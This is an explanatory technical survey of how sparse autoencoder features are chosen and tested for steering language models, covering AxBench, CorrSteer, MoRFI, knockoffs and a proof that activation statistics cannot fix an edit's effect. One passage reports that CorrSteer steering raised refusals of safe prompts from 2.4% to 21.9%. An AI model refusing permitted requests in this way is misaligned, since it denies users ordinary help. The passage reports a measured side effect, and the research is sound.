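# Causal tests for steerable sparse autoencoder features and their interactions

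## Sparse autoencoders, steering and the problem of choosing features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger model, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, or latents. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Portuguese text or error messages in code. To steer the larger model, a user pushes its internal state along a feature's direction while the model is writing, for example to see whether the output becomes Portuguese. Steering attracts interest largely because it requires no retraining of the model and no labelled examples.

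The first problem in steering is choosing a feature from a dictionary that holds tens of thousands of them, sometimes a million. Users mostly pick one by looking at the texts on which it is active, even though they will use it to change what the model writes.

### The activation vector and its decomposition

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a few dozen layers. Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, has 26 layers in its 2-billion-parameter version and 42 in its 9-billion-parameter version. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of a few thousand numbers, the activation vector $x$. Most steering work edits the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026)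 describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer, with each block reading from it and writing to it. A change to it at layer 12 therefore reaches all later layers.

Single coordinates of $x$ rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than $x$ has coordinates by giving them directions that overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes an activation for every feature,

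$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and its decoder adds the features back up into an approximation of the original vector,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is its decoder direction. The function $\sigma$ turns most activations into exact zeros. In Gemma Scope, the open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released, $\sigma$ leaves a value unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below, with a separate threshold for each feature. Training minimises

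$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0 ,$$

the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every non-zero activation. Lieberum and colleagues also hold each $d_i$ at length one, so that $a_i$ alone gives the size of the feature's contribution.

Gemma Scope dictionaries range from $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ features to $2^{20}$, about a million. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the newer Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

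The approximation is never perfect, and the remainder $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues replaced $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model was running and found that its text predictions consistently worsened more when they did this in the residual stream than in the outputs of single attention or feed-forward layers. They conjecture that a single layer adds only a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the total.

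### Editing a feature

Four edits recur in the literature. With the reconstruction error kept in place, each of them moves $x$ along $d_i$ and changes nothing else at that layer:

| Edit | Resulting vector |
|---|---|
| Addition, with strength $s$ | $x + s\,d_i$ |
| Clamping the activation at $c$ | $x + (c - a_i)\,d_i$ |
| Zero-ablation | $x - a_i\,d_i$ |
| Mean-ablation | $x + (\bar{a}_i - a_i)\,d_i$ |

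Addition works directly on $x$ and needs no encoder. Clamping takes three steps, which Jørgensen and Hansen write out: compute $\varepsilon$, replace $a_i$ with $c$ while keeping the other activations unchanged, then decode and add $\varepsilon$ back. Because the decoder is linear, every term except the $i$-th cancels, which leaves the expression in the second row of the table. Where a feature is inactive, $a_i = 0$ and clamping at $c$ is the same as adding $c\,d_i$. Where it is already active, addition adds to the existing value, while clamping replaces it.

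Zero-ablation clamps a feature at zero. Mean-ablation clamps it at its average $\bar{a}_i$ over some dataset, which removes what the feature conveys about the current prompt but keeps its usual level. The two hardly differ for a feature that is nearly always inactive, but they can differ a lot for one that is active on every prompt of a task, since zero may then be a value that the later layers never otherwise receive. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-ablation when only a single input is available, and mean-ablation, with a separate average for each token position, to test how much of a behaviour a set of features accounts for.

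If someone decodes the edited activations without adding the error back, the resulting vector is $x + (c - a_i)\,d_i - \varepsilon$. The error is lost even when $c = a_i$ and the feature has not changed, so any measured effect mixes the feature's influence with the SAE's inaccuracy. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B and in Pythia-70M, a very small research model, performance on a subject-verb agreement task collapsed. Removing the errors at attention and feed-forward layers did less harm.

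Steering methods differ in whether they include the error term. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a steering formula that decodes the edited activations without adding it. On a fixed prompt, this omission adds the same $-\varepsilon$ to the edit for every feature, so it may well leave a ranking of features unchanged. It is more likely to change the size of each effect and the fluency of the text.

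### Reading a direction with the logit lens

In its last step a language model normalises the final activation vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that last step to a vector from somewhere earlier in the model. Later researchers applied it to decoder directions as well:

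$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i),$$

where LN is the final normalisation. Sorting the result gives the tokens that the direction points to. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20. For one feature at layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the first five are all spellings of "hair".

The logit lens takes little compute because it needs no text and no run of the model. However, it skips every layer between the feature and the output. This matters less near the end of the network, where few layers remain. For a feature in an early layer, the token list leaves out most of the model's later processing and is often unreadable, although Arad and colleagues found coherent lists as early as layers 0 and 1. A coherent list provides a hypothesis about what a feature promotes, which must be tested with an intervention.

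### When a concept and a feature do not match

Two well-documented patterns can prevent a concept from having exactly one feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with examples from spelling.

Splitting occurs when a concept is spread over several narrower features. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, tokens that begin with the letter L are split between a feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Wider dictionaries tend to split concepts more, so a "math" feature in a small dictionary may become "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger one. Steering with one of these narrower features affects only part of the concept.

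Absorption is less visible. In another of these dictionaries, one feature appears to detect words starting with S and activates on most of them, but it does not activate on the token "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", activates there, and its decoder direction contains a "starts with S" component. That component is only about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly, so the component's contribution to $x$ is similar. Chanin and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the model's spelling of "short" depends on this feature. After they removed its "starts with S" component, ablating the rest of the feature had no significant effect.

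The penalty on active features explains the pattern. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active features. If the "short" feature also includes the "starts with S" direction, one active feature gives the same reconstruction. Zero-ablating the apparent S feature on "short" therefore does nothing, because its activation there is already zero, even though the information it seems to represent is still present in the model. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

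### How AxBench scores steering

Steering that is too weak has no effect, and steering that is too strong makes the model repeat one word or go off topic. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that most later work on SAE steering uses, and its score penalises all of these failures.

They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features alongside labels which a language model wrote. For each concept they drew ten everyday instructions and generated up to 128 tokens per instruction at each of 14 steering strengths. Half the instructions served to pick the best strength and the other half to evaluate it. A language model (GPT-4o mini) then gave every text three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: a concept score $c$ for whether the concept appears,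 an instruction score $r$ for whether the text relates to the instruction, and a fluency score $f$. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero.

In one of their examples, the model has to explain natural selection while being steered towards positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The SAE-steered answer opened with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the attendees. It was rated 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 1.2. A different steering method, at too high a strength, produced cheerful gibberish rated 1, 0 and 0. Its score is 0 under the harmonic mean, but would have been about 0.33 under an ordinary average.

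A text's overall score is zero if any of its ratings is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.165 for SAE steering, against 0.894 for prompting the model to mention the concept, so at least five in six of the steered texts scored zero. A dictionary in which a few features steer well and most do not steer at all could produce this average. We also cannot tell from the average whether the features or their labels are at fault. Wu and colleagues suspect the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen later came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, with SAE features they had selected and labelled using human-tagged text.

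AxBench also compares addition with clamping, and clamping did worse, at 0.088. This is odd because the two edits are the same wherever a feature is inactive. Wu and colleagues' printed clamping formula omits the function $\sigma$. Without it, the feature would have a non-zero starting value on tokens where it should count as inactive. If their code matches the formula, the experiment did not test clamping as defined above, and the result is weak evidence about which edit to prefer.

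Steering strengths are also hard to compare across papers, because each paper defines them differently. Wu and colleagues multiply a factor by the feature's largest recorded activation. Arad and colleagues multiply theirs by the largest activation of any feature on the current input. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values between 100 and 575.

### The size of the search

According to Arad and colleagues, users typically select features by the input texts that activate them most strongly. This takes little compute, because one pass over a body of text gives the activations for the whole dictionary, whereas an intervention has to be run again for every feature. However, features that are active on a concept may not steer towards it.

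*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) in effect tests AI agents in this situation. Each agent received a concept and had to find the best feature for it in a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could only use a tool that returned activations on texts it wrote, so it could not try an intervention before submitting an answer. The best agent's features scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 98.92 scored by features that experts had chosen. On steering, the best agent score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the expert-chosen features. Part of that gap may arise because some of the expert features came from public steering presets, so people had already picked them for this use.

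Testing every feature by intervention is laborious but possible for a small dictionary. The AxBench protocol, with 14 strengths and ten instructions, comes to 140 texts per feature, or about 2.3 million texts for 16,384 features. Combinations are another matter, and they are worth knowing about because the joint effect of two features can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The number of pairs is

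$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 16{,}383}{2} = 134{,}209{,}536 .$$

Testing every pair in the small dictionary with one prompt and one strength would take over two weeks at one hundred pairs per second. The AxBench protocol would require about 263 billion texts if the strength of each feature in a pair varied separately. The 131,072-feature dictionary has 8.6 billion pairs, and even the small dictionary has more than 700 billion triples. Researchers studying joint effects therefore have to shortlist features first, using a score that takes little compute for single features.

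## Scores computed from activations

Most shortlists come from an association score, which ranks features using only recorded activations and outcomes. To compute one, a researcher runs the model on a set of texts and records, for each text $j$, an outcome $y_j$ and the activation $a_{ij}$ of every feature $i$. The outcome can describe the text (e.g. whether a film review is positive) or the model's behaviour (e.g. whether it answered correctly). A feature has a separate activation at every token, so $a_{ij}$ is a summary of these, usually their maximum or mean.

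### Four common scores

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | $r_i = \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$ | How closely does the activation follow the outcome along a straight line? |
| Difference of class means | $\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}$ | How much stronger is the feature, on average, when the outcome occurs? |
| Difference in activation frequency | $p_i^{+} - p_i^{-}$ | How much more often is the feature active when the outcome occurs? |
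| Probe coefficient | $\beta_i$ | How much does the feature add to a prediction that already uses the others? |

The plus and minus signs mark texts with and without the outcome, and $p_i$ is the share of texts on which the feature is active. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the outcome from the activations. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a common form of it, logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

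$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i a_{ij})}\right) + \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |\beta_i| ,$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, $y_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a smaller $C$ drives more coefficients to exactly zero.

For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in a share $\pi$ of the texts, the first two scores are closely related:

$$r_i = (\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-})\,\frac{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\mathrm{sd}(a_i)} .$$

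Ranking by correlation is therefore the same as ranking by the difference of means divided by each feature's standard deviation. This division can change the order a lot. Suppose that half the answers are correct. Feature A is active on every answer, averaging 10 on correct answers and 9 on wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group. Feature B has an activation of 2 on 30% of the correct answers and zero on all other answers. A has the larger difference of means (1 against 0.6), but B has the larger difference in frequency (0.3 against 0) and the larger correlation (about 0.42 against 0.10).

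Unlike the other three scores, the probe coefficient depends on which other features are in the probe. If two features carry nearly the same information about the outcome, both will correlate with it, but the probe may use only one and give the other a coefficient of zero. A zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a feature is unrelated to the outcome.

All four scores need only one pass over the texts. Correlation needs only five running sums per feature (of $a$, $a^2$, $y$, $y^2$ and $ay$) and a count of the texts, so its memory use does not grow with the dataset. The probe also needs a fitting step, which uses stored activations.

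### From a correlation to a steering vector

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, turned the first of these scores into an automatic steering method. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a benchmark, mark each answer as a success or a failure, and record each feature's largest activation over the tokens that the model generated.
2. Correlate these activations with success, and take the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer.
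3. Set each feature's steering strength $c_i$ to its mean activation over the successful answers.
4. Steer with the candidates on validation data, and drop those that do not improve on the unsteered model.
5. While the model writes, add $c_i d_i$ at each remaining feature's layer, from the last prompt token onwards.

They use generated tokens because steering is meant to change the output, and activations on the prompt mostly reflect how the model processes its input. The strengths in step 3 keep each edit near the feature's natural scale, though the edit will roughly double the activation where the feature is already at its usual level.

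Cho and colleagues tested three variants. The first uses only the most correlated feature in the whole model. The second uses one feature per layer and skips step 4, which only the third includes. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B in percent, with the standard deviation between runs where it is large.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Single feature | One per layer, untested | One per layer, tested |
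|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| BBQ, ambiguous cases (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 66.1 ± 20.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 53.1 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 3.3 points on MMLU and 27.1 on HarmBench. Both come from the variant without the validation test, although the abstract also describes that test. Adding the test lowered both gains in this model, but the HarmBench difference means little because that benchmark has only 108 samples here and the runs vary widely. The variant with the test did better on BBQ and GSM8K, and Cho and colleagues found it the strongest overall on Llama 3.1 8B.

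The share of features that survive step 4 is more informative than the averages, because every candidate is the most correlated feature in its layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 survived on HarmBench and 24 of 31 on MMLU, but only 5 of 31 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In Gemma 2 2B, 7 of 25 survived on BBQ. A top correlation therefore predicted a useful effect well on some tasks and poorly on others, and the correlation itself did not indicate beforehand which tasks these would be.

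It is also unclear what causes the MMLU gain. In one run, the unsteered model scored 52.2%, or 55.4% when Cho and colleagues forced it to answer with one of the four letters, and the steered model scored 56.3%. About three quarters of the gain in that run could therefore come from giving the answer in the expected form. Steering kept 89% of the average gain after they removed all features with labels about punctuation and formatting, which is evidence against this explanation. But those labels describe the texts on which a feature is active, so a feature with a medical label might still push the model towards answering with a single letter.

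Of the MMLU answers that the untested steering variant changed, 21% went from right to wrong, compared with 41% for a fine-tuned model of about the same accuracy. Steering had a larger drawback in the safety tests. In a run at the standard strengths, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 2.4% to 21.9%.

Correlation does not seem essential to this method. Cho and colleagues also ranked features by mutual information, an association score that can detect nonlinear relationships. This gave 55.0% on MMLU and 64.8% on BBQ's ambiguous cases, close to the results for correlation. Step 4 is already an intervention, so when the tested variant works, that is evidence for using an association score to propose features and steering to check them, rather than for the score alone.

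### Strong associations and unhelpful edits

A feature can track a concept closely yet have no visible effect when someone edits it. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, observed this in small two-block transformers they had trained on artificial languages. In a language of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, one SAE feature was active when the sequence needed exactly one more expression. Whether they clamped this feature at zero, at its largest value or at minus that value, the model completed four example sequences with the right number of expressions (4, 1, 2 and 8). Clamping a feature for adjectives similarly left the mix of parts of speech in the output essentially unchanged.

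The sign of a feature's correlation with an outcome also does not reliably predict the effect of steering it. Cho and colleagues subtracted the directions of features that correlate with failure, one per layer. Accuracy should have risen if those features caused the failures, but it fell from 14.0% to 0.7% on MMLU-Pro and from 75.4% to 12.2% on the unambiguous BBQ questions. They suggest that these features are mostly inactive on correct answers, so subtracting them only adds noise.

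Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) provide a more detailed comparison in *MoRFI*, a study of forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven sets of factual questions. The share of facts that the model did not already know rose from 0% to 100% across the sets. Training on unknown facts damaged the recall of known ones. Llama answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly after training on known facts only, and 17.8% after long training on unknown facts only. The researchers aimed to find single features that would restore some of the lost accuracy.

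MoRFI selects features whose average activation rises or falls steadily across the seven sets. For each of 1,000 random resamples of the questions, it applies two statistical tests for a trend and ranks the features that pass by their total change. A feature becomes a candidate only if it ranks in the top 1,000 in every resample. These steps measure only association, but MoRFI then tests the candidates by steering at one fixed strength and runs a search over strengths on the best forty candidates.

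The best feature for Llama grew weaker as the share of unknown facts increased. Weakening it further raised accuracy to 23.8%, although the natural repair would be to strengthen it. The best result from strengthening any weakened feature was 21.7%.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues also ranked features by the difference of means between the two extreme models, one trained on known facts and the other on unknown facts. At equal list sizes, this ranking shared only 18% to 41% of its features with MoRFI's candidates. For each of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, they took the forty highest-ranked rising features and the forty highest-ranked falling features that MoRFI had rejected, and steered with each one in both directions. Only 11% of these tests improved accuracy in Llama, 24% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral. Five of the twelve features that they present as MoRFI's best did not appear in the difference-of-means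 lists.

These figures are weaker evidence against the difference of means than they appear. If a feature can help in only one of the two directions, the highest possible success rate is 50%. Counted by feature, up to 21% of the rejected features in Llama may have helped in some direction, up to 49% in Gemma and up to 65% in Mistral. The test also left out every feature on which the two rankings agreed. And MoRFI's twelve best features had already been chosen from hundreds of candidates for how well they steered, while the rejected ones had not. A fair comparison of the two scores would steer with a random sample from each list at the same strength. The experiment does show that features with a large difference of means often bring no benefit, and that ranking by this difference can miss useful features.

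### Comparison with random features

Almost any edit to the residual stream changes something, so a selected feature should have a larger or more useful effect than one picked at random. Cho and colleagues tested random features on MMLU, where the unsteered model scored 52%. Steering with one random feature per layer reduced accuracy to 6.3%, and steering with features selected using shuffled success labels reduced it to 6.2%. Both scores are well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the paper describes them as near chance. The random edits had probably stopped the model from giving usable answers, so outperforming them is weak evidence that a selected feature is useful.

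Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, made a more careful comparison for multiple-choice questions. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, eight datasets, and several wordings and answer orders for each question. They ranked features mainly by their coefficients in probes for targets such as whether the answer was wrong and how uncertain the model was. They then removed features that varied with the wording of the prompt, the letter of the correct option, the order of the options or the topic. Of 81,304 features, 2,205 passed these and some simpler filters. They chose 55 of the top 300 by how strongly each feature's decoder direction points towards or away from the correct letter, so the final choice did not depend on activations alone.

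The main outcome was the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. Each edit changed one feature, either by ablating it or by raising its activation. The 55 selected features were compared with random features that were active on test questions. For edits on the question and the answer options, the selected features shifted the margin by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146, a difference of 0.041 (95% interval [0.014, 0.067]).

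This measures the size of the shift and ignores its direction. The signed shifts average almost zero. The selected features did turn wrong answers into right ones more often than random features, in 0.189% of cases against 0.058%, and the interval for that difference also excludes zero. But in 41,280 edits, the selected features corrected only 35 wrong answers and broke 36 right ones, and the 35 corrections come from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found no clear difference between selected and random features in the rate of broken answers or in the change in the correct letter's probability.

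Two further results weaken the case for the selected features. At the last prompt token, just before the model answers, the selected features shifted the margin less than random features did (0.154 against 0.237). When Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for edit size and several other properties, the selected features' overall advantage fell from 0.041 to 0.021, with an interval that includes zero. The advantage remained only for edits on the answer options.

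Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that selects features for detecting wrong answers. A classifier using the selected features gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one in about 77.5% of pairs, compared with 76.1% for random features. Good prediction therefore does little to distinguish the selected features from others.

### A test with known ground truth

The true concepts and their directions in a real language model are unknown, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model that compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. He trained a good SAE on it that keeps only the 4 largest activations for each input ($k = 4$) and a deliberately degraded one that keeps 13 ($k = 13$). For each of the 22 concepts, he found the SAE feature whose decoder direction was closest to the true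 direction, then presented the concept alone and checked whether that feature was active. If the feature is never active, ablating it has no effect, and Bal calls the match causally inert.

In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the good one. The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that had passed the usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.90 between the two directions. That does not fit the rest of the paper, where the degraded SAE had a match above the threshold for only about 11% of the concepts, and Bal names just one of the 17 inert matches as passing it. He later repeated the experiment with fully deterministic training, which led to somewhat different SAEs. In the repeat, 18 concepts had a match above the threshold in the degraded SAE, and 3 of those matches (17%) were inert. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 matches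 were again inert.

The good SAE has two inert matches because the toy model placed some concepts in pairs on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each such line. Since activations cannot be negative, that feature is active for only one of the two concepts, even though its direction matches both almost perfectly.

At least one of these "inert" features can still be used for steering. When Bal pushed it in the negative direction, the second concept moved about 310 times as much as the other concepts did on average. A correlation or a difference of means would have ranked this feature near the bottom for that concept, because it is never active there. The experiment therefore gives an example of a usable feature that association scores would miss, but the 77% is not an error rate for those scores, because the matching score in the toy model was geometric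 and did not use activations.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one author, a synthetic model without any text, and 22 concepts, with a single training run per SAE in the repeated version. Bal also tried the procedure on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts that he defined through example sentences. Only 7 had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and 1 of those was inert.

### Knockoffs and false discoveries

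Testing every feature in a large dictionary also produces many false positives. If someone tests 32,768 features at the usual 5% level and none is related to the outcome, about 1,640 will still appear significant. Model-X knockoffs, a general statistical method for variable selection, limit the share of false positives among the selected features. Enkhbayar applied them to SAE features.

For every feature, the method generates an artificial copy, its knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the real features as the originals do, and swapping a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged. The procedure that makes the copies never uses the outcome, so a knockoff can tell us nothing about it that the real features do not. A single probe then receives all features and all knockoffs, and each feature gets the score

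$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde\beta_i| ,$$

where $\tilde\beta_i$ is the coefficient of its knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its copy, and $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. The selection threshold is

$$\tau = \min\left\{ t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{i : W_i \le -t\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{i : W_i \ge t\})} \le q \right\} ,$$

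and selecting every feature with $W_i \ge \tau$ keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below $q$.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences. With $q = 0.1$ the method selected 129 features, which implies that at most 11 had scores as far below zero as the threshold is above it. The 10% limit applies to the share of false selections averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false. The other 383 features may also carry signal, contrary to Enkhbayar's claim, because a real but weak association can easily miss the threshold.

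The guarantee also requires a good model of how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which almost never produces exact zeros. SAE activations are never negative, and many features are zero on most texts. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences, and a Gaussian copy of such a feature has a very different distribution from the original. It is unknown how much this distorts the error rate.

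Even perfect knockoffs would control only false discoveries of association. The outcome in this experiment was the sentiment that human readers assigned to each sentence, not the model's output. A feature can carry information about sentiment that no later layer uses. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected features need not be causally important and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

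### The case for a shortlist

Defenders of association scores can accept most of this, because they need the score only to shorten the list before a steering test removes the failures. CorrSteer narrowed about 426,000 features in Gemma 2 2B to 25 candidates. Loading the model, computing the correlations and evaluating on 4,000 questions took 555 seconds on one graphics card. MoRFI's trend tests left 421 of Llama's 32,768 features. Steering with each of them in both directions at one strength takes 842 evaluations, compared with 65,536 for the whole dictionary. Even if nine in ten candidates fail, the screening is worthwhile, provided that the features that pass are good enough.

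The best of several hundred candidates in the steering test will have been partly lucky, so Dimakopoulos and colleagues ran their twelve best features once on questions not used in the selection. The average gain, relative to the unsteered model's accuracy, fell only from 23.0% to 21.2%. For Gemma the drop was larger, from 14.5% to 10.4%.

Interventions can reject bad candidates but cannot recover good features that never made the list, which is a harder problem for the defence. Examples are the best features missing from the difference-of-means lists and the toy features that steer well in the negative direction. Researchers can estimate the loss by steering with a random sample of the features below the cut-off, but the estimate is imprecise if the sample is small. If none of 300 such features helps, the share that would help could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or about 160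 features in a dictionary of 16,384.

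## Why association does not determine the effect of an intervention

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) argue that there is a limit to how far better statistics can repair the failures of the scores above. They prove that, under certain assumptions, recorded activations and outcomes are compatible with an edit having an effect of any size or sign. They recommend ranking features by a quantity that uses the model's gradient, and they test it on four models.

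### The attribution of an edit

Let $H$ stand for the activations at the SAE's layer, at every token of the prompt except the first, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues this is the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta(H)$, where $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. Its average effect over prompts is $\mathbb{E}[F(H + \Delta(H)) - F(H)]$, and its attribution is the first-order part of that effect:

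$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of $H$. Multiplying it by the edit gives the change that would result if the output responded linearly.

A feature's attribution depends on the intervention, because different interventions make different edits. Steering at the last token adds the same vector $s\,d_i$ on every prompt, so its attribution is $s$ times the average slope of the output along $d_i$. Zero-ablation subtracts $a_i d_i$ wherever the feature is active, so its attribution gives more weight to stronger activations. A feature that is never active has zero attribution for ablation but can have a large attribution for steering. For example, Bal's toy feature steered well towards a concept it was never active on.

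### Two response functions, one dataset

Suppose a layer has two coordinates that are always equal on natural text, so that $H = (X, X)$, and the later layers use only the second, so that $F(x) = x_2$. On natural text the output always equals the first coordinate, so the two are perfectly correlated. But adding 1 to the first coordinate alone does not change the output. If the later layers instead computed $F(x) = x_1$, the same edit would raise the output by 1. The effect would be 5 with $F(x) = 5x_1 - 4x_2$ and $-1$ with $F(x) = 2x_2 - x_1$. All four functions give the same recorded values on natural text, and recording more prompts would not distinguish them, because the two coordinates are equal on those as well.

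The general proof follows the same idea. Let $V$ be the span of all differences between observed activations, which in the example is the line through $(1, 1)$. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation $x_0$, and define a second response function,

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0).$$

1. For an observed activation $x$, the difference $x - x_0$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. $F$ and $F_\zeta$ agree on everything in the records.
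2. An association score uses only the records, so it has the same value under both functions.
3. The gradient of $F_\zeta$ is $\nabla F + \zeta$, so the attribution changes by $\bar u^\top \zeta$, where $\bar u = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H)]$ is the mean edit. The full effect of the edit changes by the same amount.
4. If $\bar u$ does not lie in $V$, some $\zeta$ makes $\bar u^\top \zeta$ non-zero. Rescaling that $\zeta$ then produces any number at all.

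The result covers every quantity computed from observed activations and outcomes, including correlations, differences of means and probe coefficients. Assuming a linear response does not help, because the functions in the two-coordinate example are all linear. Bounding the curvature of the response does not help by itself either, because $F_\zeta$ has the same curvature as $F$.

### How far the premises hold

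The proof needs $F_\zeta$ to be a response that the model could have had. Guo and colleagues secure this by assuming that adding an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) to a possible response always gives another possible response. Log-probabilities do not satisfy this condition. They cannot exceed zero, and in models that normalise the final activation vector they stay within a finite range, whereas $F_\zeta$ grows without limit along $\zeta$. A different addition gets around the problem:

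$$F(x) + \epsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{\zeta^\top (x - x_0)}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The sine term is zero at every observed activation and has gradient $\zeta$ there, but it never exceeds $\epsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small. The attribution can therefore still take any value. The effect of a full-sized edit is also undetermined within the output's range, because nobody has observed the output at the edited activations. This argument fails if we assume that the response is both bounded and gently curved, since the two assumptions together limit how steep it can be. Even then, they may not determine the sign of the attribution.

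The other premise, that the mean edit leaves $V$, depends heavily on the data. Guo and colleagues group their prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens, and no group used for evaluation has more than 11 prompts. The observed differences in a group therefore span at most 10 dimensions, in a space with at least 768 dimensions per token, so almost any edit would leave the span. Under steering, the median share of the edit's length outside $V$ is over 99.9% in each of the four models.

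When a correlation is computed over a large and varied body of text, the activations may well vary along every direction. In that case $V$ is the whole space, the theorem no longer applies, and the observations can in principle determine the average gradient. For example, if the activations were Gaussian, a regression of the output on all coordinates together would recover it exactly. But activations built from sparse features are far from Gaussian, and common scores do not use such a regression. They are mostly computed one feature at a time, so they would not recover the average gradient even where the data determine it.

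The small groups keep the probe from mostly comparing different answers and prompt lengths. When Guo and colleagues pooled the prompts of a task, differences between the groups accounted for 63% to 82% of the median probe coefficient. Their theory also assumes that the recorded outcome comes from the model's own output. If the outcome is instead a human label, as in Enkhbayar's film-review experiment, the records do not contain the quantity that the edit would change.

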